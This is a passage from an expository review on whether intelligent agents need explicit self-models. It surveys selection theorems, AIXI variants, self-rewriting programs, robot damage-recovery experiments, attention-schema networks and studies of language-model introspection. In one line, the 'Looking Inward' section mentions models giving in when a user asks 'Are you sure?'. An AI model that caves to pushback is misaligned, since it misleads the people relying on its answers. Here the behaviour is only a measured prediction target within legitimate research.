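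The recovered model can miss rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the error for the same perfect agent with *n* = 51 can be as large as 0.02, so the estimate could be zero. But the method can work even when an agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered models was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

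The theorem does not extend to agents whose goals are all immediate. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not encode any information about *P*, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A world model becomes necessary only when the agent has to plan over several steps.

They had also assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, *δ* has to be below 0.5 and the estimate is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

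These results count against Brooks's hope that a robot could use the world as its own model, at least for long tasks. They don't show that the robot needs a self-model. In the mathematics, the agent is only a rule, outside the environment, that turns a goal and a history into an action. *P* describes how the environment responds to actions, not how the rule works or how long it takes to apply.

We could count the robot's battery charge and arm strength as part of the environment. If the other assumptions still held, a capable robot's choices would have to encode how its battery runs down. The theorem could therefore cover the robot's body as one more object in the world. It would cover the robot's reasoning only if we also included that reasoning in the environment's state, and then we would need a new account of what chooses the actions.

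The world model may also be only implicit. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an agent could look up every action in an enormous table, with one entry for each combination of goal and history. An outsider could work out *P* by comparing many entries, but no single entry gives its value, and the agent could not use *P* to answer a new kind of question.

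### What a capable agent has to remember

A selection theorem proves that an agent that performs at a given level must have certain internal structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several such theorems for agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. These theorems require only good average performance, unlike the original theorem of Richens and colleagues.

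Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. An agent that always bets on it wins 90% of the time. An agent that bets against it in a fraction *w* of cases wins 0.9 − 0.8*w* of the time, a relative shortfall of about 0.89*w*. If the shortfall is at most 5%, the agent bets against the event in at most about 6% of cases. So an agent that does well on such bets must have some way of telling likely events from unlikely ones.

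Nayebi's result about memory is more directly about what is inside the agent. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed cupboard after either putting a cup inside or taking it out. The cupboard looks the same in both cases, but the robot should bet differently on what it will see when it opens the door. If its memory were in the same state both times, it would have to bet the same way and would often be wrong. So a robot that does well on bets like this must have a memory that separates the two cases. The robot's choices depend on that memory, so the memory is closer to explicit knowledge than the table was, but it is knowledge about the cup rather than the robot itself.

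Another of the theorems sounds more like self-knowledge, though it requires only that an agent track the conditions it faces. If the agent's tasks come from different regimes, meaning conditions that call for opposite bets on the same question, an agent that does well must have an internal variable that tracks the current regime whenever the regime affects the right bet. Nayebi compares these variables to emotions, since they can influence many decisions at once, but does not claim that the agent feels anything. A persistent state of alarm might be an example. The theorem does not require the agent to represent the fact that it is alarmed.

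None of the theorems shows that an agent must model its own reasoning. The tests fix the series of actions in advance, so the agent never has to predict what it would choose to do. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. To prove with a selection theorem that an agent needs a self-model, we would need tasks whose results depend on facts about the agent, such as deciding whether to accept a repair job that must be finished within an hour. An agent that chose well would need some information about how fast it works. The theorem would still have to show that this information is explicit rather than implicit in a habit of refusing long jobs.

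*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues more directly that a sufficiently general model of the world must also represent the agent, including its memory, uncertainty and possible actions, because the agent is part of the world. But every usable model leaves things out, just as a good city map can omit the mapmaker's house. An agent needs to appear in its own world model only if leaving it out would lead to worse decisions, and then only in enough detail to prevent them.

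### AIXI, an ideal agent that stands outside its world

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, which he introduced in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its aim is to get as much total reward as possible. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more. Programs that predict the wrong percepts lose their influence. AIXI then works through every possible future up to some final step *m* and chooses the action

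*a*ₜ = argmax Σ … max Σ (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) *ξ*(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ).

Here *ξ* is the weighted combination of all the programs, and it gives the probability of the percepts *e* if AIXI takes the actions *a*. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, and each "max" picks the best action at a later step. The *r* terms are the rewards.

No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, so no program can generate its choices. AIXI therefore can't include itself among the environments it considers, because they contain only what programs can generate. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running their mind.

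This makes AIXI a counterexample to the most general form of the claim that intelligence requires explicit self-knowledge. It would learn to do well in a vast range of environments it wasn't prepared for, without an explicit model of its own reasoning. Its closest equivalent is the series of "max" terms, which assume that it will choose the best action at every later step. This assumption is implicit because it is built into the formula, and AIXI can't check or revise it.

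*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a review of work on AIXI, argues that AIXI has at least most of the properties an intelligent rational agent should have. It also suggests that self-awareness, in a technical sense, may only require an agent to have and use a model of itself that covers aspects of its own algorithm. AIXI could at best have an approximate model of this kind, because none of the programs it considers computes its choices exactly.

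But AIXI's independence from self-knowledge comes partly from the way Hutter set up the problem. A robot controlled by AIXI could learn that touching a hot stove is followed by low rewards. It could not represent the possibility that a blow to its processor would make it choose badly from then on, because AIXI's formula assumes that its later choices will be the best ones. A real machine that works near water, heat or hostile people has to allow for that possibility. AIXI also has unlimited computing time, so it never faces the problem that bounded optimality addresses. It shows that general intelligence without an explicit self-model is logically possible, but not that a machine with limited computing power and breakable parts could manage without one.

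### Agents that predict their own actions

The simplest way to model AIXI as part of the world is to treat its actions, like its percepts, as data to predict. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the theory, suggested exploring this. Wyeth and Hutter found that it can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action the agent has just taken. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match. No program can generate these sequences, and the agent might never produce them. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a technical correction to the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. So it is still unclear how well this version of AIXI would do in practice.

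In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that uses a self-model instead of planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI has a collection of policies that might describe its own behavior and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. To choose an action, it estimates how much reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as its self-model predicts.

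Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now or start a two-day project. The project gives a reward of 10 if the agent does the work on the second day and nothing if it doesn't. AIXI values the project at 10 because it assumes it will make the best choice tomorrow. If Self-AIXI's self-model predicts only a 30% chance of finishing, Self-AIXI values the project at 3 and takes the 4. If it has usually finished such projects, the predicted chance might be 80%, and it would start this one. The self-model is explicit, since the agent consults it before each choice and updates it afterwards, but it covers only what the agent tends to do, not how the agent reasons.

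An agent like this could get stuck, because if it always takes the 4, it never finds out what it would do on the second day. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run success made unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes a version of the agent that occasionally acts at random, and proves that this version's performance eventually comes close to the best possible.

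Another gap in the original proof is that the agent's own policy has to be among those the agent considers. This runs into McCarthy's problem that a program which could always predict its next action could do something else. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, avoid the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. They use it to construct a collection of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. A program could approximate the oracle more and more closely, but could never determine how close the approximation was.

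Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI arguably resembles human planning, since we make plans without knowing which ones we will follow. Self-AIXI also shows that an explicit self-model can replace a long search through possible futures. But AIXI does at least as well by searching, so in this theory a sufficiently powerful agent doesn't need a self-model.

Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from its environment, because its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents consider whole universes that contain both the agent and its environment, so what an agent learns about itself can change what it believes about the world.

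Whether an agent models itself as part of the world matters most when the world contains similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will choose the same way, it expects an average of 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

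Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, because the agent's choice does not cause its copy to cooperate. The benefit for prediction is less controversial. Knowing how you behave helps you predict an agent that resembles you. Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent that favors simple explanations will expect some similarity from the start, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. This is a good reason to give a machine a self-model if it will deal with copies of itself. But training could also produce a fixed habit of cooperating with copies, which would work just as well in the dilemma.

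### Programs that can rewrite themselves

A machine that improves itself by rewriting its own program might seem to need a self-model more than any other machine, and a program can easily have a complete description of itself. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, applies to any procedure *f* that turns one program into another. It guarantees that for some program *e*, running *e* gives the same results as running *f*(*e*). If *f* turns a program into one that prints the original's code, then *e* prints its own code.

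A finite program can't contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. But it can still print a complete copy of itself by using one piece of text twice, as in this instruction: *Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks."* Anyone who follows it will print the same instruction. The part outside the quotation marks acts on the part inside, which serves as a description. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann used the same principle to design a self-reproducing machine, which would build a new machine from a blueprint and then give the new machine a copy of the blueprint.

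*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies Kleene's theorem to self-improvement. The program it describes obtains its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish.

They also argue that some self-modifying programs must have a self-description. Their theorem covers programs capable of complete directed self-modification, meaning that the program can work out and make any change to any part of itself while leaving the rest alone. One such change is to alter nothing, which requires the program to write out its whole code, so it must be able to produce a full description of itself. Since it can't contain a literal copy of itself, it must have a compact description and some machinery to expand it.

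The theorem assumes that nothing outside the program supplies its code, and that the program computes the changes itself. Otherwise, the program could get its code from the operating system, or random mutations could change it, as in evolution. The proof also treats every modification as writing out an entire new program. A program that edits one line in place doesn't have to reproduce the other lines, so the conclusion may not hold for it.

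Even if the theorem is right, it gives little support to the necessity claim, because a generally intelligent agent doesn't have to be able to rewrite every part of itself. People, for example, can't rewire their own brains at will. Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that sustained self-improvement without human help requires an architecture like theirs.

A program can also have its own code without understanding it. The program that prints itself has a perfect description of its text but no way to identify which line makes it slow. In Barr's terms, its meta-knowledge is all syntactic, as 3-Lisp's mostly was. Zhang and colleagues prove a related limit. If some programs meet a standard of performance and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it meets that standard. So even a program with complete access to its code has no general method for determining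 in advance whether a change will improve it.

A program may still be able to tell, in many particular cases, whether a change to its own code is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes its code only when it has proved that the change is worth making, so it may miss good changes whose value it can't prove. A program can also try a change and measure the results, which requires a reliable test but no deep understanding of the code.

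A program with access to its complete code can predict its own behavior by simulating itself, but this is slow, as McCarthy pointed out. A robot deciding whether it has time to finish a repair would be better off knowing that its last ten repairs took about 40 minutes each. That fact is not in its code, and the robot could learn it without seeing the code.

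## Experiments on robots and neural networks with and without self-models

The theorems don't establish how much difference a self-model makes to a machine with limited time and breakable parts. The most direct way to find out is to test the same machine on the same task with and without a self-model. In the experiments that come closest to this, the self-model represents a robot's body, the focus of a program's attention, or the activity inside a neural network.

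### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to discover how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints and could sense the tilt of its body. It began with a random movement and recorded the tilt. Its program then generated 15 simulated bodies that might explain the reading, and looked for the movement on which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the program revised the simulations to fit the result. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate simulation to find a way of walking. When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and developed a new gait.

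This self-model is explicit, because the program uses it to plan and corrects it after damage. The researchers compared three ways of learning a self-model, two of which used random movements. In 30 attempts each, the version that looked for disagreement got the arrangement of parts right 13 times, and the others 7 and 8 times. After the damage, its estimate of the leg's length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the others. These results show how to learn a self-model efficiently, but they don't show whether the robot needed one, because the researchers didn't compare it with a robot that had no self-model.

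### Recovering from damage with and without a self-model

Koos, Cully and Mouret came closer to the missing comparison in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013). They tested four methods on a six-legged robot with 18 motors and five kinds of damage, such as a leg without power or two missing legs. Two of the methods had no self-model and improved the robot's gait by trial and error. The third was a version of Bongard's method. The fourth, their own T-Resilience, used a simulation of the undamaged robot and never updated it.

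T-Resilience looks for fast gaits in the simulation and occasionally tries one on the real robot. If a leg is missing, gaits that rely on it do much worse in reality than in the simulation. The program learns from a few such trials to predict this gap for other gaits. It then favors gaits that are fast in the simulation and have a small predicted gap. The robot therefore stops relying on the missing leg, although the program never identifies which leg is missing.

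An ordinary gait carried the intact robot 78 cm in three seconds, but the damaged robot 26 cm at most. In 25 trials, which took about 20 minutes, T-Resilience found gaits that typically carried the damaged robot between 30 and 65 cm. After the same number of trials, its gaits were typically about three times as fast as those from the other methods. When Koos and colleagues allowed equal time instead, its lead over simple trial and error was not statistically significant for two kinds of damage, though they ran each method only five times. Bongard's method found no working gait for the damaged robot. Its models of the body were sometimes wrong, and gaits that worked in simulation failed on the real robot.

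An outdated self-model still helped a program that could detect where the model was unreliable, but a program that relied too much on its newly learned self-model gained nothing from it.

A robot's model of its own body is object-level knowledge, like knowledge of how many legs a table has. But T-Resilience's estimate of the gap between simulation and reality is meta-knowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, because it concerns the reliability of the robot's own model. It is also explicit, because the program uses it to choose gaits and revises it after each trial. The experiment is therefore some evidence that explicit meta-knowledge can help a machine. But the methods also searched for gaits in different ways, so we can't attribute the whole advantage to the estimate.

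*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes a faster method, which lets a robot adapt to damage in less than two minutes without diagnosing it. The robot decides what to try using a map, computed in advance, that predicts how well thousands of different behaviors will work. This map is a self-model of the robot's abilities, even though it doesn't show which parts are broken.

### Robots that learn what they look like

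More recent robots have learned self-models from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) used five depth cameras to record a robot arm moving at random. They trained a neural network to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space at given joint angles. The robot could then check a planned movement for collisions before making it. In simulation, the network predicted that 95 of 100 planned paths around an obstacle would be safe, and 92 of the 95 were.

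They also reused part of this network to predict the position of the arm's hand. The reused network's average error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network that learned only to predict the hand's position. The second network is also a self-model, though a narrower one, so the comparison shows that learning about the whole body helped the robot locate its hand.

To test how the real arm responded to damage, Chen and colleagues disconnected one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The program detected that the arm no longer matched its predictions and searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's new shape. The inferred angle for that joint was about 90 degrees whatever the command, so the program diagnosed a broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program identified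 a change in the body's shape. It needed 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training to correct the self-model. A robot that simply learned new movements might have recovered too, but it couldn't have identified the broken motor.

Later work has made self-models easier to obtain but also exposed their weaknesses. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022), a robot with 12 joints learned how it moved and detected damage using only one onboard camera. But Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) that visual self-modelling gets much worse with noisy images or cluttered backgrounds, though cleaning up the images restored most of the performance.

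A self-model can also be inaccurate in ways its images don't reveal. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the axes of its joints. Both produced images of similar quality, but one mispredicted the hand's position by 34.2 mm on average and the other by 2.5 mm. The robot couldn't detect the problem while planning, because each model predicted that the hand would end up within about 0.03 mm of its target. The actual errors in that test averaged 7.6 mm for the first model and 2.3 mm for the second. The robot therefore has to check its self-model against something outside it.

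A more accurate self-model doesn't guarantee better performance. On a real arm, Chen and Tan's self-model predicted the hand's position with a typical error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated model based on the arm's standard design. But when the arm reached for targets without feedback, the calibrated model did slightly better on the 12 targets that both could reach, with a typical error of 4.8 mm compared with 6.0 mm.

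### An agent that can see where its attention is

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, which he calls an attention schema. An attention schema is closer to the meta level than a model of the body is, because it represents which information the system is processing.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small neural network to catch a falling ball on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. Random noise turned about half the pixels black, which hid the ball. The agent could move a "spotlight", a 3-by-3-pixel square without noise. It gained half a point, up to 5 points per game, whenever the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point when it didn't. It gained another 2 points for catching the ball with a paddle and lost 2 for missing it. The attention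 schema was a second grid that showed only where the spotlight was.

After 150,000 practice games, agents with the second grid scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking the ball, while agents that never had it scored about 0.4. The score also fell sharply when the researchers blanked out the grid after training, but that result is less informative because the agent had learned to rely on the grid.

In principle, the agents could have found the spotlight by looking for a clear patch in the noise. But a patch of nine random pixels has about a 2% chance of containing no more than one black pixel, and the grid contains dozens of overlapping patches. A typical picture therefore has about one false candidate, which an agent could rule out only by comparing several pictures. The second grid made this comparison unnecessary. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training,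 might have managed without it.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent could develop a schema for itself. They replaced the second grid's automatic display with a square that the agent could move as it liked, although it always started at the spotlight's position. The scores for tracking (out of 4) and catching (out of 2) were:

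| Agent | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| Square that the agent controls | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square that always shows the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent's own use of the square worked as well as the built-in display, even though the square didn't follow the spotlight exactly. A separate network located the spotlight 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81% of the time from the picture and the square together.

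This replicates the benefit and shows that designers don't have to supply the content of a schema. But the square may not have represented attention. The trained agent nearly always kept its spotlight on the ball, so a square that roughly followed the ball would also have indicated where the spotlight was. Unlike the 2021 agent, this one also had no memory of earlier pictures, so the square was its only way to carry information from one moment to the next. Piefke and colleagues say that a memory or a larger network might make the schema less useful. The benefit was greatest when half the pixels were black, and smaller when there was less noise or so much noise that the spotlight stood out.

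### Whether modelling one's own attention helps with others

Graziano's theory also predicts that an attention schema helps agents understand each other. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary evidence for this in agents that learned together. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the prediction with networks that classified pictures of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks. In these networks, "attention" is a set of numbers that determine how much each part of a picture influences the result. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention.

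Each network then had to judge whether a record of another network's attention was genuine or scrambled. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judgments were right 81% of the time when both networks had a schema and 53% when neither did. Accuracy was 71% when only the observed network had a schema and 55% when only the judge had one, so a schema made a network's attention much easier to judge but only slightly improved its judgments of others.

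Pairs of networks with schemas also did better in a game where both colored in a picture and lost points for choosing the same pixels. They earned 2.04 points on average, against 1.76 for pairs without schemas. But networks with schemas were no better at classifying pictures, before or after retraining on a new pair of categories.

The networks with a schema also had extra layers that switched off some of their attention, which weakens the comparison. The resulting pattern was sparser and may have been easier to tell from a scrambled one, even if learning to predict attention contributed nothing. To separate the two explanations, Farrell and colleagues would need networks that had the extra layers but didn't learn to predict their own attention.

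### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks the side task of predicting some of their own internal activity. The main tasks were to recognize handwritten digits, classify small photographs and decide whether film reviews were positive. Training minimized

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂(*â* − *a*)²/*n*,

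where *L*₁ is the error on the main task, *a* is the activity of *n* artificial neurons, *â* is the network's prediction of it, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each task counts.

A network can reduce the second term by predicting its activity better or by making that activity easier to predict. If a neuron's activity is 4 and the prediction is 3, the squared error is 1. If the network halves both numbers, the squared error falls to 0.25, although the prediction is still too low by the same proportion.

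The networks did become simpler. The connections to their outputs varied less in strength, and an estimate of how many parameters they effectively used was lower than for ordinary networks on all three tasks. Their accuracy improved slightly on the film reviews but otherwise stayed about the same or fell slightly. The smaller digit networks stopped learning their main task properly when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

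These networks probably did not have explicit self-knowledge. No part of the network used the predictions. In the digit networks, the layer that made the predictions received the same activity it had to predict, so it only had to learn to copy its input. Premakumar and colleagues also removed the prediction outputs before measuring complexity, so the networks kept the benefit without the self-model. This suggests that self-prediction was useful during training but unnecessary afterward.

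### Large networks that nobody gives a self-model

If a small network fails without a supplied self-model, that is weak evidence about large networks, which might learn their own. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single large network that controls many kinds of robot, including bodies unlike any in its training. It can also adapt to locked or damaged limbs, which it never trained on. Earlier controllers of this type used only the last few hundred milliseconds of experience, but this one can use a much longer record, including previous attempts, and keeps adjusting over several seconds.

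Such results make it hard to argue that a robot needs a separate, designed self-model to cope with damage, though one may still be useful. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that methods which adapt a robot's control directly often rely on the damaged robot resembling one they have simulated, whereas self-modelling can handle very large changes but needs more data. People can also give a robot facts about itself. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that predicts a robot's motion partly from a description of the damage in words. Users could change the model's assumptions about the robot by changing the description.

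In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) argues that certain kinds of self are necessary, using formal proofs and three simulated experiments on the abilities that systems lack without them. The simplest kind of self distinguishes what the system did from what it observed, which lets the system learn about causes. But Bennett's conclusion is about human-like consciousness, and a robot could make this distinction by keeping a log of its own commands, without any model of its abilities.

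The success of a network like LocoFormer also does not show that it lacks a self-model. A robot with a locked knee has to move differently from an intact one, so by Nayebi's argument about memory, something inside the network must differ when the knee is locked. Researchers could test whether this information about the knee is explicit by locating it and changing it so that the network treats a working knee as locked. If only the gait changed, the information might be part of a fixed habit. If the robot also avoided stairs and requested a repair, the network would be using the same information about itself for several purposes, as it could with an explicit self-model.

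## Whether language models know their own states, and what follows

LocoFormer copes with damaged limbs although nobody gave it a self-model, but controlling robots is a narrow skill. Large language models are a harder test of the necessity claim, because they are good at a wide range of tasks and nobody designed a meta level for them either. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, settled a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Models have also improved quickly at ordinary work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

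A model like this would refute the necessity claim if it were generally intelligent and had no explicit self-model, but neither condition is settled. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most of the projects, so a defender of the claim can say that it isn't generally intelligent yet. Training may also have produced a self-model that nobody designed.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on introspection, which is only one way to gain self-knowledge. Suppose a model has read that models like it are bad at long multiplication, so it uses a calculator. If it can consult and revise this fact, it has some explicit self-knowledge, but from reading rather than introspection. Introspection would help when the facts change, because a model that knew itself only from its training text might not notice that further training had made it good at multiplication.

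### Two conditions for strict introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strict sense. One is privileged access, meaning that the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone.

Models can seem to meet this condition when they don't. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reports a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. A different model that sees the same request and sentence can estimate the temperature just as well. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with an experiment in which models sorted sentences into groups that researchers had defined by the models' internal activity. The models did well, but so did a simple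 classifier that saw only the words' initial codes, before the network processed them. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups in a way unrelated to meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common group.

The other condition is second-order representation, which means that the model represents one of its own representations. Privileged access doesn't guarantee this. A model uses its internal activity to judge whether a film review is positive, yet nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule might always be right even though nothing in the system represents the alteration as such. They compare second-order representation to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp.

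Other researchers use less demanding definitions of introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give privileged access a smaller role. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) keeps privileged access but defines it in practical terms. A model introspects if it gets information about its own states more reliably than an outsider could with any method that uses no more computation.

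### Models that predict their own behavior

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second character of its response if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

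The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same facts about Llama. On sets of questions that neither had trained on, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o's behavior was also easier for GPT-4o to predict (49.4%) than for Llama (36.6%). The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, without giving it any questions about its new behavior. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behavior.

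Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out what they would say and then extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of their own responses or the tone of a film review they would write, since a long text is too much to simulate in one step. They also had no advantage at predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but say that it requires nothing second-order. In that respect it resembles Evans's method of finding out what one believes.

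*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. These probabilities directly measure what a model has learned about the language. For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ that differed only slightly, the researchers calculated log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂) and asked the model questions such as which was the better English sentence. If the model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, but the study found no such advantage.

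Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in their random starting values. The models usually answered questions about grammar correctly. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and its answers matched the probabilities of near-identical models about as well. The same was true when they asked the models which word was more likely to come next. They conclude that the knowledge models use to answer questions about grammar is distinct from the knowledge they use to produce sentences.

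Training may explain some of the difference, because Binder's models had practiced predicting themselves and Song's had not. Song and colleagues also object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity between models. A model that resembled Llama more closely than GPT-4o does might have predicted Llama nearly as well as Llama predicted itself.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that newer models, even without special training, predict their own behavior better than other models can predict it, but this doesn't answer the objection about similarity. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to guess what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing. Its guesses were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. Naphade and colleagues conjecture, based on the activity of a smaller model, that asking for a prediction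 makes the model analyze the dilemma more broadly. If so, GPT-5.2 improved its prediction by thinking more about the dilemma, and may not have considered itself at all.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the study found no sign of privileged access. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems a fair summary of the results on prediction.

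### Noticing an injected concept

Another approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activity after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after similar requests about other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected one. The text didn't show whether a pattern had been injected, so a correct answer required privileged access.

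With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) succeeded in about 20% of trials. To succeed, it had to first report an injection and then name the concept. None of Anthropic's released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model once replied that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The model also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

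Lindsey also tested whether a model uses such information for anything else by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asking about it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into its activity before that point. The model apparently uses traces of its earlier activity to judge whether it meant to say something. This is closer to practical self-knowledge than reporting an experimenter's injection is.

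### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. With injections at the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 and 50 control trials. The models named the right concept at most about 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

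Wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into a reply, while right ones could take more than 40. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model mentioned the concept much less often but detected the injection almost as often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is, much as people make up reasons for their choices. Part of the effect may not be detection, because with one of the stronger injections Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it said yes more often to the question about injections.

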